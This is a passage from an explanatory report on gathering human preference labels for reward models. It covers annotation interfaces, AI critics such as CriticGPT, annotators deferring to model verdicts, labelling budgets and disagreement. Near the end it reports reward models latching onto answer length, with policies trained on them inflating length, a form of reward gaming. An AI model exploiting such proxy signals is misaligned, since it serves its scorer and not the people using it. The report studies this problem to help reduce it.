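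But agreement can rise without better judgement. If DxHF led participants to favour the response with more relevant claims, and the original crowdworkers tended to do the same, the two groups would agree more often even when both were wrong. Testing the screen on pairs with a known right answer would help show whether judgement improved.

### The simulation and the smaller study

Before recruiting people, Shi and colleagues simulated annotators on 50 pairs of responses to compare scoring whole responses with scoring their claims. A language model gave each response a helpfulness score, and the simulated annotator chose between the two using the Bradley-Terry formula. The formula multiplied the score gap by a number, β, so a higher β made the annotator more likely to choose the higher-scoring response. All the claim-based versions did better than whole-response scoring when β was below 2,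 and the version that used both relevance and links did best at every β tested.

How the researchers combined the scores may explain some of this. The text describes the score for a set of claims as an average, but the printed formula adds the claim scores. Suppose two whole responses score 0.7 and 0.6. With β at 1, the simulated annotator picks the better one 52% of the time. If each response is split into ten claims, scoring 0.7 each in one and 0.6 each in the other, the totals are 7 and 6, and the annotator picks the better response 73% of the time. If the simulation used totals, splitting a response made the annotator more reliable simply by widening the gap between the scores.

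Another 36 people compared the full version of DxHF with one that had no links and one that did not fade less relevant claims. Accuracy was 66.7% with the full version, 65.7% without links and about 63% without fading. With 108 judgements per version, that is about 72, 71 and 68 correct answers, and these differences are too small to show which feature matters. Participants rated the full version the most useful, but the Google pilot is a reason not to rely too much on such ratings.

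Shi and colleagues don't recommend DxHF for judging tone, style or coherence. Splitting a task can also leave out the question people are meant to answer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini divide hard questions into subtasks and pass the subtasks it was unsure of to people. This didn't improve results on questions about whether an AI was being deceptive. The model had divided the conversations by subject, such as gardening advice, and none of the subtasks dealt with deception.

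### Letting a model look for mistakes

DxHF makes differences easier to see, but annotators still have to spot the mistakes themselves. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to help with this. CriticGPT quotes suspicious lines of code and comments on each. In one example, ChatGPT had to write a function that opened only files inside a folder called "/safedir". Its code checked whether the file's path started with that name. CriticGPT pointed out that someone could bypass the check with a similarly named folder, such as "/safedir_old".

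CriticGPT caught substantially more of the subtle bugs inserted into model-written code than contractors did when reviewing the code without help. The team paid other contractors to insert and describe the bugs, and to check that a critic model missed each one at least once in three attempts. The reviewers came from the pool that labelled ChatGPT's training data, had a median of five years' experience with Python, and took a median of about 50 minutes per example. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons.

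CriticGPT's critiques also contained more imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than people's did. McAleese and colleagues could make the critiques longer or shorter, but longer ones that caught more real bugs also contained more imaginary ones. They don't know which balance would help annotators most.

Contractors who started from a CriticGPT draft wrote more complete critiques than contractors working alone, and they reported fewer false problems than CriticGPT did by itself. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own. Their critiques were no more complete than CriticGPT's, so their main contribution was removing its mistakes.

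The team also ran a critic on ChatGPT training responses that one annotator had rated "flawless", most of which had nothing to do with code. When the critic reported a problem, a second annotator read the critique and reviewed the response. In 24% of these cases, the second annotator said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check without critiques, second annotators gave similarly low ratings 6% of the time.

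The gap between 24% and 6% reflects more than how much the critiques helped people see mistakes. The critic had already selected responses that were more likely to contain one, and some annotators may have accepted wrong criticism. The team also did not train a model on the improved labels to see whether it wrote better code. McAleese and colleagues warn that a critic could introduce its own consistent biases, which might make training worse.

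### When annotators follow the model

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind varied how much help annotators saw while judging whether single sentences from Gemini's responses were accurate. An automatic fact-checker searched the web, picked out quotes, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. Ten groups, averaging 72 people each, saw different parts of its output or none of it. The main results cover the 280 sentences on which the checker was least confident, where human judgement is most valuable.

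| What annotators saw | Accuracy when the checker was right | Accuracy when the checker was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Two opposing arguments | No clear change | No clear change |
| Quotes, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Clearly lower than with no help |
| Quotes, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Clearly lower than with no help |

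Showing the selected quotes alone was the only design that helped annotators when the checker was right and didn't harm their accuracy when it was wrong. It raised overall accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%, although the rates in the table give about 67.4% without help, so the gain may be slightly larger. Annotators who also saw the checker's reasoning and verdict tended to follow them even when the checker was wrong.

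Whether showing a verdict is worthwhile depends on how often the checker is right:

change in accuracy = share right × gain when right − share wrong × loss when wrong

The checker was right on 60.5% of these 280 sentences. When it was right, showing annotators its quotes, reasoning and verdict raised their accuracy by 14.7 points, so a drop of 22.5 points when it was wrong would cancel the benefit. Across all 1,918 sentences in the test, the checker was right 87.7% of the time. If the gain were the same there, even the largest possible drop on the remaining sentences would not cancel it. Showing verdicts is therefore least useful on the difficult cases that a team would most want people to judge.

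The quotes also stopped clearly helping as annotators gained practice. In a later round, annotators' unassisted accuracy on the full test had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the difficult sentences, the quotes no longer made a clear difference, and showing the full output with its confidence made annotators less accurate. A team that adds assistance for new annotators should test it again once those annotators have gained experience.

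Xu and colleagues showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, with explanations, on 122 questions where the model had little confidence. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 points when the model was right and 5.3 points when it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be chance. People tended to stick to the first suggestion even when the second was correct. The evidence of harm is weaker here than in the fact-checking experiment, because accuracy didn't fall when the model was wrong. But the results suggest that most of the benefit came from people accepting correct answers rather than catching the model's mistakes.

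Model suggestions can also make people more confident without making them faster. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people label themes in quotes from community conversations. On the main dataset, people took an average of 54 seconds per quote without suggestions and 66 to 91 seconds with them, partly because they also had to rate the suggestions. With suggestions, they felt more confident and their labels moved towards the model's. The model therefore scored higher when the researchers tested it against those labels.

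In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people corrected tables that a model had already filled in. Those who liked AI less were more accurate because they corrected more of the model's errors.

A simple way to reduce over-reliance on a model's advice is to have annotators record a judgement before they see it. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which this worked. The team can also compare the judgements made before and after seeing the advice. If the later judgements match the advice more often even when it is wrong, annotators are deferring to the model.

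### What search and running code add

Even annotators without assistance could search the web in the fact-checking experiment, so the gain from the quotes came from having relevant passages already picked out. Seeing the checker's search results without the selected quotes made no clear difference.

OpenAI's contractors could run code and look up manuals but still missed many bugs that CriticGPT found. McAleese and colleagues did not compare these contractors with others who couldn't run code, so the results don't show how much running code helped. Running code reveals a crash or a wrong output if the annotator tries the right input, but it would have revealed the "/safedir" problem only if the annotator had thought to test a similarly named folder.

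Access to different tools can also affect comparisons between human annotators and model judges. *Skywork-Reward-V2* gives its model judges the human annotators' guidelines but removes the instructions on web search for models that can't browse. When such a model disagrees with a person about a recent fact, it may be because only the person could look it up.

### Mouse movements, gaze and time

Annotation software can record how people read, as well as what they choose. Chang and colleagues collected 695 comparisons from 59 workers, recording mouse and gaze positions about ten times a second. They then tried to predict which response each worker preferred.

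| Information used for the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Text of the request and responses | 55.5% |
| All features, including mouse and gaze | 60.7% |
| Best 50 features | 64.2% |
| Best 50 features, without gaze | 62.7% |
| Best 50 features, without mouse | 60.9% |

People tended to spend longer on the response they liked and to read more of it. The mouse cursor's position was especially informative for long responses, because people had to move the cursor into the text box to scroll.

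The headline figure of 64.2% is probably too high because the researchers chose the best 50 features using all 695 comparisons, including the ones on which they then tested the predictions. The 60.7% figure, which uses all features, avoids this problem. Some features also cover the time when workers were entering their preference, so their mouse movements could have revealed the answer.

Chang and colleagues used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models with DPO, and GPT-4.1-mini scored the models' responses from 1 to 10. Training on predictions that used mouse data but not gaze raised the average score by 0.35 points, compared with 0.12 for predictions from text alone and 0.11 for the workers' actual choices. But training on the actual choices used a different loss because those choices had no confidence scores. Adding gaze to the mouse data reduced the gain to 0.19,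 even though it made the predictions more accurate. A human check was consistent with these results but covered only 30 prompts with one model.

A predictor that needs mouse data can't score a new response until someone has read it, so it can't replace an ordinary reward model. It may be more useful for quality control. If an annotator never scrolls to the second half of one response, the team could ask someone else to judge the pair.

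Response time is even easier to record but harder to interpret. A fast choice may mean that one response was clearly better or that the annotator barely read either. Time spent on each response is more useful than the total because it can show that someone ignored one of them. Gooding and colleagues also found that agreement was related to how often annotators changed their top choice before submitting. Recording these changes could help a team find difficult comparisons without asking annotators how sure they were.

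Collecting these signals reduces annotators' privacy. Chang and colleagues obtained consent, did not record video and anonymized worker IDs, but they warn that their findings could encourage companies to track people without permission. Browsers ask users before a website can use the camera, but not before it records mouse movements. A team that collects mouse data should tell annotators and, where possible, keep only summaries, such as how far they scrolled.

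### Cheaper changes to the screen

Randomising which response appears on each side takes almost no effort. It doesn't make any one judgement more accurate, but it stops position from consistently favouring one model. Chang and colleagues found from gaze data that people read the two sides differently, and HelpSteer2's annotators chose the second response more often. Suppose annotators choose the right-hand response 55% of the time when two responses are equally good. A model that always appears on the right would win 55% of comparisons against an equally good model, but with random placement it would win 50%.

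Hiding model names is also easy, though the evidence that it helps is indirect. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, telling people that suggestions came from AI made no notable difference to how helpful they found the suggestions. But *Bias in the Loop* suggests that attitudes to AI can affect judgement, and annotators may have stronger opinions about particular companies. McAleese and colleagues hid the sources of all critiques from the people comparing them. Removing names from the screen isn't always enough, because some responses mention the model that wrote them.

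Both responses should appear in the same font and column width, with the same formatting for headings and lists. Gaze data suggests that layout changes where people look, but not that it changes which response they choose. Chang and colleagues randomly asked models to use bullet points, and knowing whether they had done so did not improve predictions of people's choices. Consistent display is still sensible, since an annotator may otherwise reject a response only because the software failed to format it.

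A minimum reading time is easy to enforce, but people can wait without reading. Shi and colleagues excluded participants who spent less than ten seconds per response, and Chang and colleagues required at least 90 seconds per conversation. Neither team tested whether its limit improved judgement. A 300-word response takes over a minute to read at 250 words a minute, so a ten-second limit catches only the most careless annotators. A longer limit would slow down people who can already see that one response is wrong.

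There is better evidence that requiring written reasons helps find careless work than that it improves judgement. Chang and colleagues had workers summarise each conversation and removed 24 of the 83 workers for weak or non-committal summaries. Those 24 had done 9.4% of the tasks. But Wu's experiment with swapped responses showed that people can write convincing reasons for choices they never made. Asking for reasons on a random sample of comparisons would catch some careless annotators and take much less of annotators' time than asking on every comparison.

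## How should a labelling budget be divided among people, repeat judgements and models?

A better interface can make each judgement more accurate, but a team with a fixed budget still has to decide how to spend it. The team can have people judge more preference pairs, ask several people to judge the same pair, hire better-qualified annotators, or have a language model do some of the labelling.

### One judgement on many pairs, or several on a few

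Suppose annotators pick the better of two responses 70% of the time and their mistakes are random. The majority of three annotators is right whenever at least two of them are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 ≈ 0.78

With five annotators, the figure is 84%. But three or five votes per pair cost three or five times as much as one, and the team could have spent that money on labelling new pairs.

To compare the two options, count a right choice as +1 and a wrong one as −1. If annotators are right with probability p, their choices average p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. At 70% this is 0.4, while perfect annotators would average 1. Random scatter shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels, so a signal 0.4 times as strong needs 1 / 0.4², or 6.25, times as many labels to stand out equally clearly. A label's value compared with a perfect one is therefore roughly

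value = (2p − 1)²

This gives 0.16 for one annotator who is right 70% of the time. The table applies the formula to 15 judgements.

| How the team uses 15 judgements | Accuracy of each label | Value of each label | Total, in perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 pairs, one judgement each | 70% | 0.16 | 2.4 |
| 5 pairs, three judgements each | 78% | 0.32 | 1.6 |
| 3 pairs, five judgements each | 84% | 0.45 | 1.4 |

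Labelling three pairs once each trains a reward model better than labelling one pair three times. A team can narrow the gap by asking for a third judgement only when the first two disagree. This gives the same majority verdict with an average of 2.42 judgements per pair instead of three, and raises the total in the middle row to 2.0.

These totals assume that a new pair costs almost nothing to prepare. If preparing a pair costs as much as judging it once, one judgement and three judgements per pair give almost equal totals. Repeat judgements are even better value when an expert has to write each prompt or an agent takes an hour to produce each run.

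The same formula helps a team decide how much to pay for skill. An annotator who is right 90% of the time produces labels worth 0.64, four times as much as those of one who is right 70% of the time, so it is worth paying the better annotator up to four times as much per label. Raising accuracy from 70% to 75% makes each judgement worth 56% more, so an interface that achieved this would be worth using even if each pair took 50% longer to judge.

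A team can estimate p by having two people judge the same pairs. If both are equally accurate, make mistakes independently and see the better response equally often on each side, Cohen's kappa equals (2p − 1)². Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers had a kappa of roughly 0.26 in 2022, which would mean they were right about 75% of the time if every disagreement was a mistake.

### When repeats are worth the money

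Test sets are a good place for repeated judgements. If test labels are right 70% of the time, a perfect reward model scores 70% and one that is right on 90% of pairs scores 66%. If each label is instead the majority of five judgements, they score 84% and 77%. A very large test set with single labels could still show which model is better, but its scores would be a poor measure of how good either one is. Many of the apparent failures would also be label errors.

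Repeat judgements don't help when annotators share a bias. Suppose they tend to favour long responses, so when the shorter one is better they choose it only 40% of the time. A majority of three then gets these pairs right 35% of the time, and a majority of five 32%. Collecting single labels on more pairs doesn't fix this either, so the team needs different annotators or clearer guidelines.

### Is disagreement error or information?

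So far we have assumed that one response is better and that any other choice is a mistake. Teams that take majority votes or discard split pairs make the same assumption, and some evidence supports it. People miss false claims and click carelessly, and some have no settled preference to report. HelpSteer2's reward model improved when the team dropped outlying judgements. An assistant also has to give some answer, even when its users would disagree about which is best.

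The split pairs themselves provide evidence for the other side. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues conclude that taste or an unclear request influenced more than three quarters of the disagreements. Apart from length and ambiguity, annotators disagreed about formatting (20% of the sampled pairs from MultiPref and 32% of those from HelpSteer2), style in creative writing (14% and 22%), and how technical a response should be (10% of both). One prompt asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. This can reasonably be read in two ways, and one response described itself as robust and scalable, while the other showed a command prompt and waited for input.

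Sorting the causes required judgement. When three of the researchers independently classified 50 pairs from each dataset, their agreement (kappa) was just under 0.6.

A team that wants to keep this information could skip the majority vote and train on every individual label. When Zhang and colleagues tried this, the reward model became less confident about all pairs but still couldn't distinguish those that annotators disagreed on from those they agreed on. They then trained a reward model to predict an average score and a spread for each response, with a wide spread for responses that some people love and others hate.

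To test the new reward model, researchers ranked pairs by how divided it expected annotators to be, then measured how often a pair that divided annotators ranked above one they agreed on. Random ranking would score 50%. On MultiPref, an ordinary reward model scored 46% and the new one 62%, although both predicted annotators' choices about equally well. At 62%, the predictions are too unreliable to settle whether a particular pair is divisive, but they could help a team choose which pairs to send to more people.

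A simpler method gives each annotator a reliability, β, which multiplies the score gap as in the DxHF simulation. If A scores 1 higher than B, an annotator with a β of 2 picks A 88% of the time, and one with a β of 0.3 picks it 57% of the time. The method treats disagreement as noise and assumes that some people's choices are noisier than others'. A careful annotator who likes short answers would look unreliable, even though their choices are consistent. Liu and colleagues describe extensions that let reliability vary by topic or give each annotator their own scores. They argue that a team must first decide whose preferences to estimate, such as those of the average user, a particular group or each individual.

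Ghafouri and colleagues suggest having the same people repeat some comparisons weeks later, which would help to separate taste from noise. More votes help mainly where annotators often change their minds.

### Varied annotators need varied responses

A team that treats disagreement as information has to recruit people who are likely to disagree. For PRISM (2024), Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk to 21 language models and rate the responses. The dataset links the ratings to what participants reported about themselves, so researchers can study how preferences differ between groups.

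But varied annotators can express different preferences only if the responses differ. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model writes only secular replies, the team can't learn this preference from either group's choices, however many people it recruits.

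To find out how common this is, they surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts with four responses and picked a favourite. The researchers had selected three of the responses to express opposing values or a balance between them. For most prompts, the responses contrasted either traditional with secular values or security with self-expression. People's choices varied widely within every country. The 21 language models the researchers tested leaned towards secular and self-expressive answers in English.

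The survey probably overestimates how much individuals differ. Each person saw only about 14 prompts on these two contrasts, and the main analysis excluded every choice of the fourth response, an ordinary one from Llama. With so few choices per person, random clicking alone would make some people look traditional and others secular.

The lack of variety in the models' responses is clearer. When the researchers sampled four responses independently from a model, on average only 15% of the sets contained a traditional response and 30% contained one that emphasised security. When they asked the model to write all four at once and make them "represent diverse values", the figures rose to 60% and 53%.

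This also affected training. With PRISM's original responses, none of the four methods the researchers tried could reliably teach a model to favour any of these values, even though the responses came from 21 models. All four methods worked much better with varied sets written by a single model. The researchers used this approach to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of responses, so the dataset can be used to study disagreement as well as to cover a broad range of responses.

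A small team can vary the responses by adding little more than a line to the prompt. However, a model prompted for diverse values may produce text that it would rarely produce otherwise. Mixing varied and ordinary sets of responses would also show annotators the mistakes that users are likely to see.

### Testing annotators and revising the guidelines

A qualification test works best when it targets the distinctions that annotators are likely to confuse. For *HarmThoughts* (2026), Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues used 16 labels to classify sentences from the reasoning of models that had complied with harmful requests. Some labels depend on context. For example, "This activity is illegal" counts as a real warning if the model then refuses, but as an empty disclaimer if it goes on to help. The screening test focused on labels that are easy to confuse in this way, and eight of the 12 candidates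 scored above the 60% pass mark.

Short tests are imprecise, though. If the pass mark is 15 out of 20, a candidate who is right 70% of the time has a 42% chance of passing, and one who is right 80% of the time has a 20% chance of failing. OpenAI used 30 problems to select annotators for PRM800K and kept testing them afterwards. Continued testing gives a team more chances to correct early selection mistakes.

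Another risk is that a preference test that includes matters of taste will select people who share its writer's taste, which raises agreement without improving accuracy. The test should use pairs in which one response contains a definite mistake or ignores the request.

Disagreements in a pilot can also expose faults in the guidelines. Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, had ten professional annotators label the same 50 or so items from each of seven datasets. They collected the annotators' questions, gave everyone the same answers and revised the guidelines before the main round. Even so, Fleiss' kappa in the main round ranged from 0.39 for judging whether a text revealed private medical information to 0.84 for sorting bills into 31 categories. Clear guidelines therefore don't guarantee high agreement, though annotators can agree closely even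 when there are many categories.

The eight annotators for *HarmThoughts* worked in two groups of four, and each group labelled over 300 sentences. Before they discussed their disagreements, kappa was 0.74 in one group and 0.80 in the other. The annotators and researchers then reviewed the disputed sentences together and tightened the definitions. Four judgements per sentence would be excessive for ordinary training data, but these labels served as examples for a model that labelled everything else.

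Annotators may also paste the task into a chatbot and submit its answer. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated in 2023 that between 33% and 46% of crowdworkers had used a language model for a summarising task. When this happens, the team pays human prices for model labels and may not notice, because copying can inflate agreement. If two of three annotators submit the same answer from a chatbot, that answer wins the majority vote and agreement looks better. A team can check for copying by planting pairs that popular chatbots are known to get wrong. An annotator who repeatedly makes the chatbot's mistakes has probably been copying from it.

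### Which pairs to show

Pairs with an obvious winner are easy to label accurately but teach the reward model little, because it could have predicted the result. Liu and colleagues give the standard formula for the information in a comparison. With a single feature, it is

information = P × (1 − P) × (difference between the responses)²

P is the probability that an annotator prefers the first response. If the feature is simply quality, so that the difference is also the gap in scores, the formula gives these results:

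| Gap in scores | Chance of picking the better response | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.002 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.17 |

In this simple case, the most informative pairs have a fairly clear winner, because responses that nearly tie barely differ and comparing them reveals almost nothing. But real responses differ in many ways and can be evenly matched without being alike. If one is accurate but curt and the other is friendly but vague, people's choices show how they weigh accuracy against friendliness. The best pairs to show therefore differ in content but have no obvious winner.

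In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) got larger differences between the responses in a pair by drawing them from different prompts. For example, an annotator might compare an answer about eggs with one about tax. They simulated annotators with existing reward models, adding more mistakes when two responses had close scores. With 40,000 labelled pairs, reward models trained on cross-prompt comparisons selected better responses than those trained on pairs that shared a prompt.

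Cross-prompt pairs helped more when the ordinary pairs, made of two responses to the same prompt, were close in score. The researchers scored ten responses to each prompt and, in one test, paired the two in the middle. Reward models trained on these pairs often failed to improve on the original language model, while cross-prompt pairs helped substantially. When the researchers paired the best response with the worst, cross-prompt pairs were no longer needed. Two randomly chosen responses to the same prompt were about as close in score as the middle two, so the problem could be common in practice.

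This result should be tested with people before anyone redesigns a labelling project around it. The simulated annotators only compared scores they already had for every response, whereas a person would have to decide whether a good answer to an easy question beats a fair answer to a hard one. The scores are also questionable for this purpose, because reward models normally learn only from score differences between responses to the same prompt, which does little to put different prompts on the same scale. Varying the responses to a single prompt should provide much of the benefit and gives annotators a question they can answer.

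Sun and colleagues also varied the share of wrong labels from 5% to 38%. Bradley-Terry training did best when fewer than 10% were wrong. With noisier labels, it did worse than a simple classifier trained to predict whether each response had won or lost its comparison. Human preference labels are usually in this noisier range, so a team could try both methods on the labels it already has.

### Choosing pairs by uncertainty

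Instead of choosing pairs at random, a team can use its current reward model to find pairs whose labels are hard to predict. The model might give each response a 50% chance because people were evenly split on thousands of similar pairs, or because its training data didn't cover the subject. Another label would help much more in the second case. Choosing the pairs closest to 50% treats both cases alike, whereas choosing those with the most uncertain gap between the two responses' scores would favour the second. One way to estimate this uncertainty is to train several reward models and compare their predictions.

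A small score gap is also a poor guide to human disagreement, as the ordinary reward model's below-chance result on MultiPref showed.

The review by Liu and colleagues includes newer methods that choose the annotator as well as the pair. On an evenly matched pair, a label from someone with a reliability of 2 gives four times as much information as one from someone with a reliability of 1. Choosing annotators by reliability makes sense for sending code to programmers, but on matters of taste it would send most pairs to people who agree with the current reward model and give everyone else less influence.

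The theory behind these methods is more developed than the evidence. Many use approximations that suit simple reward models, and Liu and colleagues note that the quality of these approximations for deep networks hasn't been fully studied. The best practical figure is still the 2.6-fold saving in step labelling that OpenAI estimated using a model in place of people. A team that tries active selection should keep part of its budget for random pairs, to check whether the selected pairs improve the model more.

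### What a model can label

Language models provide the cheapest labels. After the human round, Kakkar and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 label all 56,931 sentences in *HarmThoughts* for $22.38. Ke and colleagues paid $4,078 for 52,500 human labels, or nearly eight cents each. At that price, one human label for every *HarmThoughts* sentence would have cost about $4,400. Another team might pay more for the model labels, because the published token count averages 593 per sentence, which seems too low to include the full reasoning, 16 definitions and examples every time.

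To check the model's labels, Kakkar and colleagues compared how often each label appeared in the human and machine data, and found very similar proportions. But if the model mistook ten real warnings for empty disclaimers and ten empty disclaimers for real warnings, the proportions wouldn't change. It would be better to hold back some of the 691 human-labelled sentences and count how many the model labels correctly.

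Ke and colleagues compared models with people more directly. They counted a label as correct if at least two of five annotators had chosen it. Their best system used three models as annotators and a fourth to settle the result. It adjusted its instructions using 200 human-labelled items per task.

| Task | People | Best model system |
|---|---|---|
| Private medical information | 93.9% | 93.5% |
| Billing categories | 94.7% | 92.6% |
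| Topics of social posts | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| Product image categories | 83.5% | 60.8% |
| Medical terms in text | 82.8% | 35.9% |
| Average of all seven tasks | 88.9% | 74.7% |

The comparison favours people, because a label needed two votes and each person's own label counted as one. A person therefore had to match only one of four colleagues, while a model had to match two of five people. Finding medical terms also accounts for nearly half of the average gap. The underlying models were open ones from 2025, so newer models may do better. None of the tasks involved choosing between responses, so the results are better evidence about following detailed guidelines than about judging preferences.

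Models were not always cheaper either. Adjusting the system cost an average of $101 for each of the four text tasks, not counting the human labels it learned from, while one human label on each of a task's 1,500 items would have cost about $117. Models save money on much larger datasets, which spread the cost of the adjustment over many more items.

A model judge can pick a clear winner in preference pairs that divide people. Zhang and colleagues found that a commonly used judge named a winner in 73.8% of MultiPref pairs on which annotators disagreed and 73.1% of those on which they agreed. When annotators were split between a response that complied with a request and one that refused it, the judge chose the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. A team that trained on these labels would be taking a side on a disputed safety question without having decided to.

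There is good reason to divide the work between people and models by type of pair. In *Hybrid Preferences* (2024), Miranda, Wang and colleagues trained a model to predict which pairs would benefit most from human labels, and sent the rest to a language model. The mixture produced better reward models than either source alone. Human labels were particularly useful for prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns. In 2025, Skywork-Reward-V2 divided the work in the same way on a far larger scale. People verified a relatively small set of preferences, which the team used to guide language models in processing 40 million pairs. The team then trained its reward models on 26 million of those pairs.

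### A worked budget of $10,000

Suppose a team wants a reward model for a general assistant and makes these assumptions:

- A human judgement takes five minutes and costs $2.
- Annotators who pass the screening pick the better response 70% of the time, with random mistakes.
- A model label costs 2 cents. The model is right 80% of the time on most topics, but only 30% of the time on a fifth of the pairs, where it has a consistent bias.
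- Generating responses costs almost nothing.

| Purpose | Human judgements | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Screen 25 candidates on 20 pairs each | 500 | $1,000 |
| Have ten annotators pilot the guidelines on the same 50 pairs | 500 | $1,000 |
| Build a test set of 200 pairs, with five judgements each | 1,000 | $2,000 |
| Label 2,750 training pairs once | 2,750 | $5,500 |
| Have the same people judge 150 pairs again weeks later | 150 | $300 |
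| Have a model label 10,000 pairs, including those 2,750 | 0 | $200 |
| Total | 4,900 | $10,000 |

The 2,750 single judgements are worth about 440 perfect labels. Spending the same $5,500 on three judgements per pair would cover 917 pairs and be worth about 296 perfect labels.

The model labels look like much better value, at 7,250 extra pairs for $200, but using all of them would teach the reward model the wrong preferences on the biased topics, where about 1,450 mostly wrong model labels would outweigh 550 mostly right human ones. The team can detect this from the pairs with both kinds of label. The model should match the annotators on about 62% of pairs in the unbiased topics and only 42% in the biased ones, a difference that is easy to see with hundreds of pairs. The team can then drop the model's labels on the biased topics and keep the other 5,800, which are worth about 2,100 perfect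 labels.

Under these assumptions, most of the training signal comes from the model, and the human labels are most useful for showing where to trust it. A bias towards long responses could affect every topic equally, so comparing human and model labels by topic might not reveal it. The team should also compare them by length, formatting and whether the response refuses the request.

If the pilot's kappa is 0.04 instead of the expected 0.16, and the annotators' explanations suggest mistakes rather than differences in taste, the annotators are right only about 60% of the time. Each training label would then be worth a quarter as much as planned. One label from a specialist who is right 85% of the time would be worth 12 of theirs, so the team should instead spend the remaining $8,000 on fewer, better-qualified people, even at several times the price.

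## How do collection choices show up in the trained model?

Spending a labelling budget well reduces random mistakes but does little about preferences that annotators share, such as a slight liking for long answers. A reward model learns any shared preference that helps it predict annotators' choices, and training the language model to score well on that reward model then reinforces the preference. As a result, a preference barely visible in the labels can come to dominate what the language model writes.

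### How a 55% habit grows

Suppose annotators pick the longer of two equally good responses 55% of the time. To predict this with the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model has to score the longer response higher by

log(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.20

Suppose half of the language model's responses are long, and a team uses best-of-N selection. If all N responses are equally good, the selected one is long unless all of them are short, so the probability of selecting a long response is 1 − 0.5^N, or 75% for N = 2 and 94% for N = 4. Annotators' slight preference for length has this large an effect because selection always takes the highest-scoring response, however small its lead.

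Real responses differ in quality, which weakens the effect. The table shows how often the selected response is long for different standard deviations of the quality scores, assuming the scores are normally distributed and independent of length.

| Spread of quality scores | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (all equally good) | 75% | 94% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.2 | 63% | 74% | 86% |
| 1 | 53% | 55% | 59% |

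The habit therefore matters most when the candidates are close in quality.

Reinforcement learning lacks this protection. If training fully optimised the score minus the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, it would multiply the odds of a long response by e^(0.20 / penalty weight), regardless of how much quality varied. With a penalty weight of 0.04, the odds would rise about 148-fold and 99% of responses would be long. With a weight of 0.12, 84% would be long. Real training stops before this optimum, so the actual shift would be smaller.

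### Length

In WebGPT, a dataset of human comparisons between long answers to questions, annotators preferred the longer answer 55.7% of the time, though some of those answers were presumably also better. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train a 7-billion-parameter language model, whose average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens.

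One study grouped answers into bands of 20 tokens and compared scores within each band to see how much of the improvement in reward came from length. Only 2% of the gain remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% on a set of synthetic chat preferences and 53% on technical questions from Stack Exchange, where users' upvotes served as labels.

The reward model relied on length far more than the annotators did. Its scores for different answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.72 with answer length. Singhal and colleagues found that it learned little from most pairs and scored the two answers in them nearly equally. Its confident predictions, right or wrong, mostly favored the longer answer.

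They also replaced the reward model with a rule that rewarded answers for approaching a target length. The resulting model beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% with the real reward model. Language models simulated the annotators and may themselves favour length. But the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of comparisons, even though those answers were longer than the ones from the model trained with the length rule. Training for length must have changed the content too, perhaps by making answers more descriptive.

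The researchers then tried several remedies. Each cell below gives the average length in tokens and the win rate against standard training. A dash means they reported no usable result.

| Remedy | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | Synthetic chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
| Balance the preference pairs by length | – | 148, 57% | 82, 44% |
| Add pairs with a response to the wrong prompt | 139, 49% | 256, 58% | 112, 44% |
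| Raise the drift penalty from 0.04 to 0.12 | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
| Rescale the reward scores | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |
| Subtract reward for length | – | – | 72, 44% |

No remedy for length bias worked on every dataset. One remedy, balancing, discards pairs until the longer response wins as often as it loses at each difference in length. On Stack Exchange, balancing produced answers that were shorter and better liked. On WebGPT, the reward model trained on balanced data predicted only 52.6% of choices correctly, so it could learn little from those labels besides length. Collecting clearer labels might have helped more than any adjustment to training.

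All of these remedies apply after the labels are collected. A team can also address length in the annotation guidelines, as Nvidia did for HelpSteer2 by telling annotators to prefer the shorter response when everything else was equal. This changes the labels, but may also teach the reward model to favour short answers. The experiments on WebGPT don't show which approach works better.

### Confident style

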